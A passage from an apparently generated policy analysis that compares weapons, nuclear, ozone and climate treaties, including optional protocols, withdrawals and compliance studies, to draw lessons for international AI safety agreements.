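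Their best argument is that states that joined Protocol I may follow its rules because they promised to, not because they believe custom requires it, so their conduct is weak evidence of what outsiders owe. Taken far enough, however, this argument would make it almost impossible for a successful treaty to become custom, because hardly any outsiders would be left to provide the evidence. The American lawyer Richard Baxter described this paradox in 1970.

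Bellinger and Haynes were also persuasive about some details. One ICRC rule requires armies to respect and protect humanitarian relief workers. Under Protocol I, relief workers need the consent of the state where they work and must keep to the terms of their mission. The ICRC's rule contains neither limit, so a state that refused the Protocol could appear to have a broader duty than one that joined. Henckaerts, who co-wrote the study, replied in the same issue of the ICRC's journal and defended the use of official statements as evidence of practice.

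Customary law therefore narrows the gap between treaty members and holdouts most on rules the holdouts accept, as with Article 75. Few governments claim a right to torture prisoners or deliberately attack civilians. But a holdout can still argue that it isn't bound by the more detailed rules about attacks. Customary law also means a state gains less by leaving a treaty, because it remains bound by any rules that have become custom and can't withdraw from those.

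### The weapons convention that lets states choose

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, was designed for partial adherence. Its main text sets out general procedures, and separate protocols limit specific weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins, and it can later accept others or leave one and keep the rest. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The Convention has 128 parties, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

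The United States joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1995 with two protocols and accepted three more in 2009, though it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons near civilians when it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives. Letting states choose among protocols can bring in a reluctant state early, but it also lets that state start with the rules that restrict it least.

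Since 2014 the parties have discussed a possible further protocol on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly done this, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

The talks made some progress in 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the Convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from a draft list of elements. An expert group adopted its final report, including the elements, by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a UN meeting (United Nations, 2026). Campaigners then asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons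 Threat*, 2026).

Most countries at the review conference in Geneva wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate for experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

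Governments that block a protocol they could decline probably expect that, if many others joined, it would put pressure on non-members and might eventually contribute to customary international law. An option to decline therefore does not guarantee that reluctant powers will let others go ahead. Supporters could move the talks to a forum without a veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might then stay away.

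### Withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munition bans

Supporters of a landmine ban faced the same choice in the 1990s and left the consensus forum. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a finished treaty, and 122 did, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines and allows no reservations. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

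No country left the Mine Ban Treaty for more than a quarter of a century. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). All five are on or near Russia's borders. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that they cited the "security situation in our region". Russia, which is not a party to the treaty, had used mines extensively in Ukraine.

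The five states used Article 20, which allows withdrawal after six months. The last exit, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. A state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. This stops a member from abandoning the ban just when it would matter, but it also gives a member that fears war a reason to leave early. A long notice period in an AI treaty could similarly prompt states to leave at the first sign of a rival's progress.

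The treaty allows no reservations, so a state with a long border and one dangerous neighbour could not keep mines for that border alone. It had to accept the whole ban or leave. An exception for threatened borders might have kept some of the five states that left, but it would have made the treaty much weaker.

Ukraine was already at war and could not leave the treaty in time. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, but that December the other members concluded that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The general law on breach is also of little help to Ukraine, because Russia never joined the treaty and so cannot breach it. Ukraine remains a member but uses and produces mines, including some that it 3D-prints and drops from drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees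 return to Syria* (2026), which cites the annual Landmine Monitor.

Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the separate ban on cluster munitions, in March 2025. That treaty's withdrawal clause, also Article 20, has the same six-month wait and wartime limit. The other four states had never joined the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries, which probably includes some that signed without ratifying, and reports no confirmed use by any state party.

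By December 2026, exits had not spread to countries far from Russia, which suggests that one departure is not enough to cause another. Norway, which borders Russia, stayed in the landmine ban. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined it in 2025, and Lebanon followed in 2026 despite conflict at home. The ban now has 162 members, down from 166 in December 2025. At the September 2026 conference on cluster munitions, Timor-Leste declared that it intended to join the treaty banning them, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*.

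Fear of Russia explains the withdrawals better than imitation does, though the two are hard to separate. The five governments gave notice within eight weeks of each other, and each probably found it easier to leave because the others were leaving too. Lithuania and Finland also planned to cooperate on making mines, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

The mine ban lost five of its 166 members, but the change in weapons is proportionally larger. According to the Landmine Monitor, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. Poland's mines alone would equal more than a quarter of the about 55 million that members of the ban had together destroyed.

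The ban also appeared to influence some countries that never joined. From 2002 until at least 2024, the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident and transferred them only to Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. That restraint may be ending, as the investigative group Bellingcat reported that American aircraft appeared to have dropped mines in Iran in 2026. The White House declined to comment.

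Other holdouts have made joining depend on what their rivals do. Armenia told the signing conference in 1997 that it supported the mine ban but would join only if its neighbours showed a similar commitment. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) still lists this as Armenia's position. A country that sets such a condition can therefore stay outside a treaty for decades without refusing outright to join.

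### Two studies of conduct in war

Political scientists have tested whether armies behave better when their governments have ratified the laws of war. Two well-known studies of wars between states reached different conclusions.

James Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, scored how well each side in twentieth-century wars complied with the law on nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical weapons. He compared each side's score with its enemy's conduct, its form of government and whether both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Armies tended to treat their enemies as their enemies treated them, especially when both sides had ratified. Democracies complied better if they had ratified, but ratification made no clear difference to how well other governments complied.

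*Covenants without the Sword*, by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco (2006), examined only the intentional killing of civilians, in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that parties to the Hague or Geneva treaties killed fewer civilians than other states, even among democracies or in wars where both sides had joined. Strategy mattered much more. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars to seize territory.

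Much of the difference comes from which issues each study covered. Morrow found the best compliance on chemical and biological weapons and the worst on the treatment of civilians, the only issue Valentino and colleagues studied. A leader who orders an army not to use gas can usually enforce the order and quickly learns if the enemy has used it. Soldiers can kill villagers without orders, and the other side may not find out or may be unable to tell whether anyone planned the killing, so retaliation works poorly.

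The two studies also measured different things. Morrow graded conduct against a legal standard, while Valentino and colleagues estimated deaths. A state that stopped mistreating prisoners but continued to starve enemy cities would improve in Morrow's data but not in theirs.

The two studies still disagree about democracies, and neither can prove what ratification caused. Armies may match each other's behaviour for reasons other than the threat of retaliation. For example, a war for national survival may make both sides more brutal, whatever either does first. Governments that intend to obey the laws of war may also be more likely to ratify, which would bias the results.

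Most of the wars in both studies took place before Protocol I existed or had many members. The studies therefore provide more evidence about the core treaties than about whether a state that declines a protocol behaves worse than one that accepts it.

### Lasting membership and obedience

A government that tortures prisoners gains little by leaving the Geneva Conventions. It would announce its intentions, wait at least a year, and still owe most of the same duties under customary law. It is easier to deny the torture or reinterpret the rules. In 2002 the Bush administration decided that the article on civil wars in the 1949 Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda detainees. The Supreme Court rejected that reading four years later, and the United States remained a party throughout.

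States that accept more treaties have not reliably behaved better. Russia is a party to Protocol I and the United States is not, yet in 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, the kind of attack that Protocol I restricts.

The ICRC counts more than 130 current armed conflicts, twice as many as 15 years earlier (Lauber, 2026, *ICRC Vice President*). It has also observed more violations, including attacks on hospitals and other health facilities. Some of the increase in violations may come from the larger number of wars, so it does not prove that the average army has become less likely to follow the rules. But the Geneva Conventions' stable membership of 196 states has not prevented the increase.

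Poland and Finland left the landmine ban before making any mines, and they could hardly have planned factories for millions of them in secret. Their exits reduced the ban's membership, but they suggest that both governments thought the treaty bound them. Ukraine stayed in the treaty and broke its rules, so a count of withdrawals would make it look more faithful than Poland or Finland.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

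The rules on treating prisoners are a loose comparison for AI safety commitments, because abusing prisoners rarely wins a war, while a developer that skips safety tests might win a race. The landmine ban is a closer comparison, because mines have military uses and a feared rival outside the ban had them. Even so, a country that gave up frontier AI might have no good substitute, whereas armies that gave up mines could rely on other weapons.

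The mine ban can protect people in countries that join it even if others stay out. Croatia finished clearing its known minefields in 2026, and its farmers are safer whether or not Russia joins. The ban has failed to protect people in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined and which accounted for half of the 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. Securing AI models against theft may also help when only some adopt the commitment, but a ban on superintelligence would not work that way.

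Armies can usually see a gas attack or a minefield, but a developer can train or use a dangerous model unnoticed in a private data centre for months, so the reciprocity that Morrow found would be harder to sustain. States also command their own soldiers, while most of the people who would have to follow an AI treaty work for companies.

Customary law is unlikely to fill the gaps soon. A safety practice would become custom only if governments adopted it widely and treated it as law, so it would not be enough for every leading company to follow it. The rules on prisoners developed over decades of wars, while developers can replace a frontier model within months.

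## Nuclear, biological and environmental treaties with optional parts

Treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate restrict things that governments and companies want to make or use, so they resemble AI safety agreements more closely than the rules on prisoners do. Nearly every state joined the core treaty in each field, but the optional parts fared very differently. Most states accepted extra nuclear inspections, while a plan to inspect biological laboratories collapsed before anyone could sign it. Almost every party to the ozone treaty accepted its first four amendments, but the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

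### Optional nuclear inspections

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Five of them (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) may keep nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament. The rest promise not to acquire any and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they can expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

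The original checks covered only the sites and materials that a state declared. NTI (2021), an American security organisation, explains that Iraq and North Korea got around them easily. If a state declared a research reactor but secretly enriched uranium in a workshop elsewhere, inspectors could account for all the material at the reactor and never see the workshop. In 1997 the IAEA therefore adopted a model Additional Protocol, under which a state gives the agency more information and lets inspectors visit other places at short notice. A state can decline the protocol and remain in the NPT.

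The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* lists 143 states with a protocol in force at the end of 2024. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) adds three more since then, bringing the total to about 146. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 states without nuclear weapons that had both a basic safeguards agreement and an additional protocol at the end of 2024, and 47 that had only the basic agreement. The other six states on the IAEA's list have nuclear weapons. One of them, India, accepted a limited protocol without ever joining the NPT.

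After a state accepts the protocol, the IAEA still has to evaluate whether all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. By June 2026 the agency had concluded that it was in 75 states, and it was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements.

Brazil is the best-known state to decline the protocol on principle. Under its 2008 defence strategy, it will accept further inspections only after the nuclear powers have advanced towards disarmament, according to Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The same report mentions a more practical concern, protecting commercial secrets in the enrichment technology Brazil developed itself. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) still insisted that protocols are voluntary and may not be made a condition for exercising rights under the treaty.

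Brazil also argues that it has a good alternative. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, run a joint agency that inspects both countries alongside the IAEA. In 2015 the two agencies were making about 60 visits a year to Brazil's 25 nuclear facilities. Each country has a strong reason to look for cheating by the other. But the assurance Brazil cites concerns declared material, so the joint system does not fully replace a protocol meant to find undeclared sites.

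Brazil has held this position for 18 years without leaving the NPT or, as far as the IAEA can tell, diverting any declared material. Its partial adherence has therefore been stable. Its condition looks less likely to be met than in 2008, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads has expired.

Countries that export nuclear technology can encourage others to accept the protocol by making it a condition of supply, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some states ratify it for this reason. In July 2026, however, the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which has refused the protocol. The agreement supports Saudi plans to enrich uranium and does not require the protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. Saudi officials have openly threatened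 to seek nuclear weapons if Iran gets them (Arms Control Association, 2026). Congress can still block the deal, but if it takes effect, Saudi Arabia will get a benefit that other states accepted inspections to obtain.

### Iran's retreat and North Korea's exit

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It began to apply the protocol provisionally in January 2016, under a deal that lifted sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Because Iran had never ratified the protocol, it could drop the extra inspections without breaching the protocol itself.

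Iran next cut back the core inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its basic agreement by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. By the end of the month, Iran's parliament had passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The EU maintains that Iran cannot suspend the basic agreement under any circumstances. Inspectors have since visited some undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones.

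The original finding of non-compliance came before the attacks that Iran says caused it, although the attacks do explain much of the lost access. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, separates the June 2025 finding from a June 2026 resolution that told Iran to declare its remaining uranium. This makes it more convincing than the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), which dates the finding to June 2026, a date that would support Iran's account. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran can now verify how much is left.

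In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any penalty. Members of Iran's parliament argue in Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* that Iran accepted intense supervision but got neither security nor the promised benefits, and that inspections helped its enemies choose targets. Iran's foreign ministry said in November that the country was still a party to the treaty and had not decided to leave, according to the Russian magazine Profile.

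Governments could make the same complaint about an AI treaty, because declaring their largest data centres would give rivals a list of places to attack. They would want strong assurances about who could see the list.

North Korea is the only state to have used the NPT's exit clause. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already completed all but one day of the notice period, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

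Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) note that North Korea's reasons in its 1993 withdrawal notice were an American and South Korean military exercise and the supposed bias of the inspectors. North Korea was relying on a notice almost ten years old. A drafter could prevent this by stating that a suspended notice lapses. The other parties have never settled whether the exit was valid, and the UN still includes North Korea in its count of 191 parties.

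South Korea and Japan, the countries with the most to fear from a North Korean bomb, stayed in the NPT, probably more because of American military protection than because of anything in the treaty. The parties have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row, most recently in May 2026 because of a dispute over Iran, but no party has left since 2003.

### New START without inspections

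New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It had no optional parts, so Russia created its own form of partial adherence. On 21 February 2023 it suspended the treaty and refused inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States stopped sharing data too. An analysis for the Russian International Affairs Council points out that on-site inspections had already been on hold since the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020.

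The limits largely held for the next three years. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large-scale breaches, but an American government report said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile, so once inspections stopped, each side could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

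In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but later rejected it, and the United States never formally replied, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty, which had already used its only permitted extension, expired on 5 February 2026.

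The American government gave two reasons for not continuing New START. The treaty did not cover Russia's many short-range weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, and it left out China, which is rapidly building more warheads. Thomas DiNanno, the official in charge of arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL (2026)). China was much weaker when the United States and Russia signed the treaty in 2010, so its absence mattered more every year. A deal between the United States and China on AI could fail in the same way if developers elsewhere began to catch up.

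### A biological weapons ban with nobody to check it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It provides for no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official records. It remained a party in good standing while it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

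From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators after a suspected violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose secrets belonging to American drug companies and defence laboratories.

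The first argument was serious, because a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory, and staff can clean out a fermenter before visitors arrive. But a government planning a large secret programme would still have had to lie on its declarations and risk discovery, which the Soviet Union had not had to do. The other states could have adopted the protocol without the United States, as supporters of the landmine ban had done with their treaty four years earlier, but they chose to wait for consensus, and the negotiations ended.

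In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose mandate again includes compliance, verification and possible legally binding measures, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). The group has moved slowly. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the meetings, counted 50 working days spent on substance and only ten left before the group must report to a review conference in 2027. The parties held no substantive discussions at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024.

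Countries have kept joining the Biological Weapons Convention despite the lack of progress. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the total to 190 members, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Membership places almost no burden on most countries, because they never wanted biological weapons and the convention has no inspections.

### How the ozone treaty made joining worthwhile

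The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Despite its name, it works as a core treaty, and its 198 parties include every UN member. Its first version only required parties to halve their use of CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments added other chemicals, and each binds only the states that ratify it.

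The parties can also make the rules stricter without asking every government to ratify. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries can bring forward the phase-out date of a listed chemical for everyone. A state that loses the vote must comply or leave, so members don't split into groups that follow different versions of the same limit. An AI treaty could use such votes to lower a cap on computing power as algorithms improve, although a leading AI power might refuse to join a treaty that let others outvote it.

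Members of the Montreal Protocol also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They restricted trade in products that contained CFCs as well. As a result, a country that stayed out could not easily supply its own refrigerator factories or sell to the largest markets.

The parties combined the threat of trade limits with help for poorer countries. These countries received ten more years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid the extra cost of changing their factories to safer chemicals. China and India had refused to join without such money. After governments agreed to create the fund, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided several billion dollars. Without it, the trade limits might have led both countries to build their own CFC industries.

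Companies helped too. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes and came to support international limits. The trade rules applied in the same years that giving up CFCs became cheaper, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the treaty's success.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer but heat the planet. The parties counted 155 ratifications in October 2023 and 169 in November 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). In August 2026, Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The other 24 parties to the Montreal Protocol have not ratified, although the Ozone Secretariat had urged all parties to do so by October 2026.

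From 2033, the amendment's members may not trade HFCs with states that have not joined. The amendment also lets very hot countries delay their first limits by at least four years, but by the end of 2025 none had made full use of the exemption, according to IIR's *Looking back on 2025*. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, with strong support from manufacturers that already made HFC replacements. The Senate has never approved a climate treaty that limits carbon dioxide.

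Under the ozone treaty, countries report their own production and no inspectors search for secret factories, but measurements of the atmosphere provide a check. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

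### Climate treaties and repeated American exits

The core climate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, requires countries to report on emissions and cooperate but sets no binding cap. Governments later adopted two more treaties under it, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for industrialised countries but none for China or India. A few months before governments adopted it, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement. President Clinton signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The United States, then the largest emitter, therefore remained a party to the core treaty without joining the protocol.

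Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave, and its environment minister said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly to buy emission credits from other countries. The exit took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended. Canada stayed in the framework convention and later joined the Paris Agreement.

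The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their targets for the first period, some by buying credits. The record would look worse if it included Canada, which withdrew. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but took no targets for the second period. Governments ratified the second-period targets so slowly that the targets became legally binding only on 31 December 2020, the last day they covered.

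Paris avoided much of this trouble by letting each country write its own target. A country must have a target and report on its progress, but it pays no penalty for missing it. Almost every state joined, and the United States has since gone in and out with each change of party in the White House:

- It joined in 2016 under President Obama.
- It left on 4 November 2020, because President Trump had to wait until the agreement was three years old to give notice, and then another year for the exit to take effect.
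- It returned on 19 February 2021, 30 days after President Biden took office.
- It left again on 27 January 2026, one year after Trump's second notice.

This time the United States is also leaving the core treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the exit date. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

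The American exits have not led other states to leave the Paris Agreement. The only other states outside it are Iran, Libya and Yemen (VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*), none of which had ever joined. But the United States is the world's second-largest emitter, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes, so its exit alone removed a large share of the emissions that the agreement covered.

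### Three possible causes of stability

The table gives the latest counts. It leaves out New START, which had only two parties and has expired.

| Field | Core treaty | Parties | Optional part | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191, counting North Korea | Additional Protocol | About 146, including India |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention | 190 | Verification protocol | None, as it was never adopted |
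| Ozone | Montreal Protocol | 198 | Kigali Amendment | 174 |
| Climate | Framework convention | 198, with the US until February 2027 | Kyoto Protocol | 192 |
| Climate | Framework convention | As above | Paris Agreement | 194 |

Verification affects whether anyone notices a broken promise, but it does not explain why states stay in a treaty. The biological convention has 190 parties and no inspectors, while North Korea left the NPT after inspectors became suspicious. The Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme for nearly two decades under a treaty without checks, whereas atmospheric measurements exposed the illegal CFCs within a few years. New START's limits survived the loss of inspections, but only for three years and with satellite monitoring still in place.

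An AI agreement could reproduce part of this. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably find most of the sites capable of a frontier training run. They would have much more trouble telling what the chips inside were doing, or finding a small team adapting a model it had already downloaded. No equivalent of an air sample would reveal a secret training run afterwards. Checking smaller AI projects would therefore be more like verifying a ban on biological weapons than a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals.

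How little a treaty requires of states better explains whether they join and stay. Many states joined the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, which required little of most of them, while Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it faced the cost of meeting its target. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also requires little of most members, because they would not have built a bomb anyway. The states that wanted one most either stayed out or, like North Korea, left. But even an undemanding treaty can lose members. The United States left the Paris Agreement, although it could have set itself an easy target, because the president objected to the agreement itself.

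AI negotiators can keep the costs of incident reports and basic safety tests low, and such duties would probably attract many members. They cannot keep costs low for a treaty that stops or greatly slows frontier development, because frontier AI has no substitute, whereas CFC producers could sell another chemical. That would change if researchers found a way to make powerful AI safe at little extra cost, and governments could speed up this research by funding it.

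The feature of these treaties that an AI agreement could best copy is withholding benefits from outsiders. It worked for ozone, where countries joined even when the duties were expensive for them. The climate treaties withheld almost nothing from outsiders, and the United States could leave the Paris Agreement without losing access to any market. Members of an AI treaty could withhold advanced chips, as one draft proposes, and could also restrict access to cloud computing or to their markets for AI services. Following the ozone example, they could announce the date of the restrictions years ahead and pay for testing and security in poorer countries that joined.

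The Saudi agreement shows how such a system can fail. A benefit encourages states to accept inspections only if suppliers refuse to sell to those that don't, and a supplier may prefer to keep the contract or the alliance. Chip restrictions would also do little to keep the United States or China in an AI treaty. The United States designs most of the best chips, China is building its own industry, and each has a home market large enough to support its developers. The two countries could use the restrictions to bring in others, but would need a different reason to bind themselves.

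## Statistical studies of ratification, reservations and withdrawal

States usually comply with the treaties they join and rarely leave them. Researchers who compare many treaties have found it much harder to tell how often the treaty is the reason they comply. The better studies suggest that joining can change what a government does, but by far less than a simple comparison of members with non-members implies.

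### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose 100 states consider an invented treaty that requires them to make developers test powerful AI models. Forty already require tests and 60 do not. Of the 40, 36 join because they already comply. Four of the other 60 join for the publicity. No state then changes its laws, so 90% of the 40 members require tests, compared with about 7% of the 60 non-members. This gap comes entirely from which states joined, but it makes the treaty look extremely effective.

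If joining shamed two of the four publicity-seekers into requiring tests, compliance among members would rise to 95%. The treaty would have raised its members' compliance by five percentage points, but the gap between members and non-members would be 88 points. This is the selection problem, which arises because states often join a treaty for reasons that would have led them to comply anyway.

By the early 1990s, many scholars thought that states kept their treaties without much threat of punishment, and that most breaches came from unclear texts or weak administration. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states may choose treaties they can easily keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

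They argued that the important feature of a treaty is its depth, or how much it changes what states do, and that deeper treaties need stronger punishment. In their main example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

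Arms control and trade provide some support for the view that deeper commitments come with stronger enforcement. The second American–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons had little enforcement, but it also let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40%, roughly as both sides had planned. When governments agreed to deeper trade cuts in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators more automatic. In one set of environmental agreements, depth and enforcement had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

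This argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that a later agreement cut long-range warheads by about 40% without provisions for punishing violations. They discount it because the Soviet Union had collapsed, which is reasonable, but similar explanations could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample.

### The dispute over currency restrictions

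The best test of the selection problem concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promises not to restrict current international payments, for example by stopping an importer from buying dollars to pay a foreign supplier. Members can stay in the IMF for decades without accepting the article, so it works much like an optional extension. Once they accept it, they cannot formally take the promise back.

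In data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, while the others did so in 76%. In a 2000 study, the political scientist Beth Simmons still found a substantial effect after accounting for measurable differences between the countries, such as economic growth.

But von Stein (2005) pointed out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that much of the change came before countries made the promise. Among countries that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they accepted it. The IMF generally urged members to accept only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Some governments had probably also become more committed to open markets, which would lead them both to accept the article and to comply with it. Von Stein therefore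 used a model designed to account for unmeasured differences, and concluded that the promise itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and make it more embarrassing for them to stop when circumstances change. They also found a technical fault that made von Stein's estimates unreliable. They instead paired countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that had not.

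More than a decade later, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (2018). Like von Stein, they allowed for unmeasured differences, but made less rigid assumptions about the form of those differences.

| Study | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions after accepting Article VIII |
|---|---|
| Simmons, 2000 | Up to 27 percentage points, fading after about five years |
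| von Stein | About 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points in the year after acceptance |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 6 points for countries that accepted, lasting about a decade |

The estimates do not all measure quite the same thing, and some are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 24-point estimate runs from 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins also showed that the choice of method explains much of the disagreement. When they removed only the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the estimate for countries that had just used restrictions rose from about 10 points to 14, still far short of 27.

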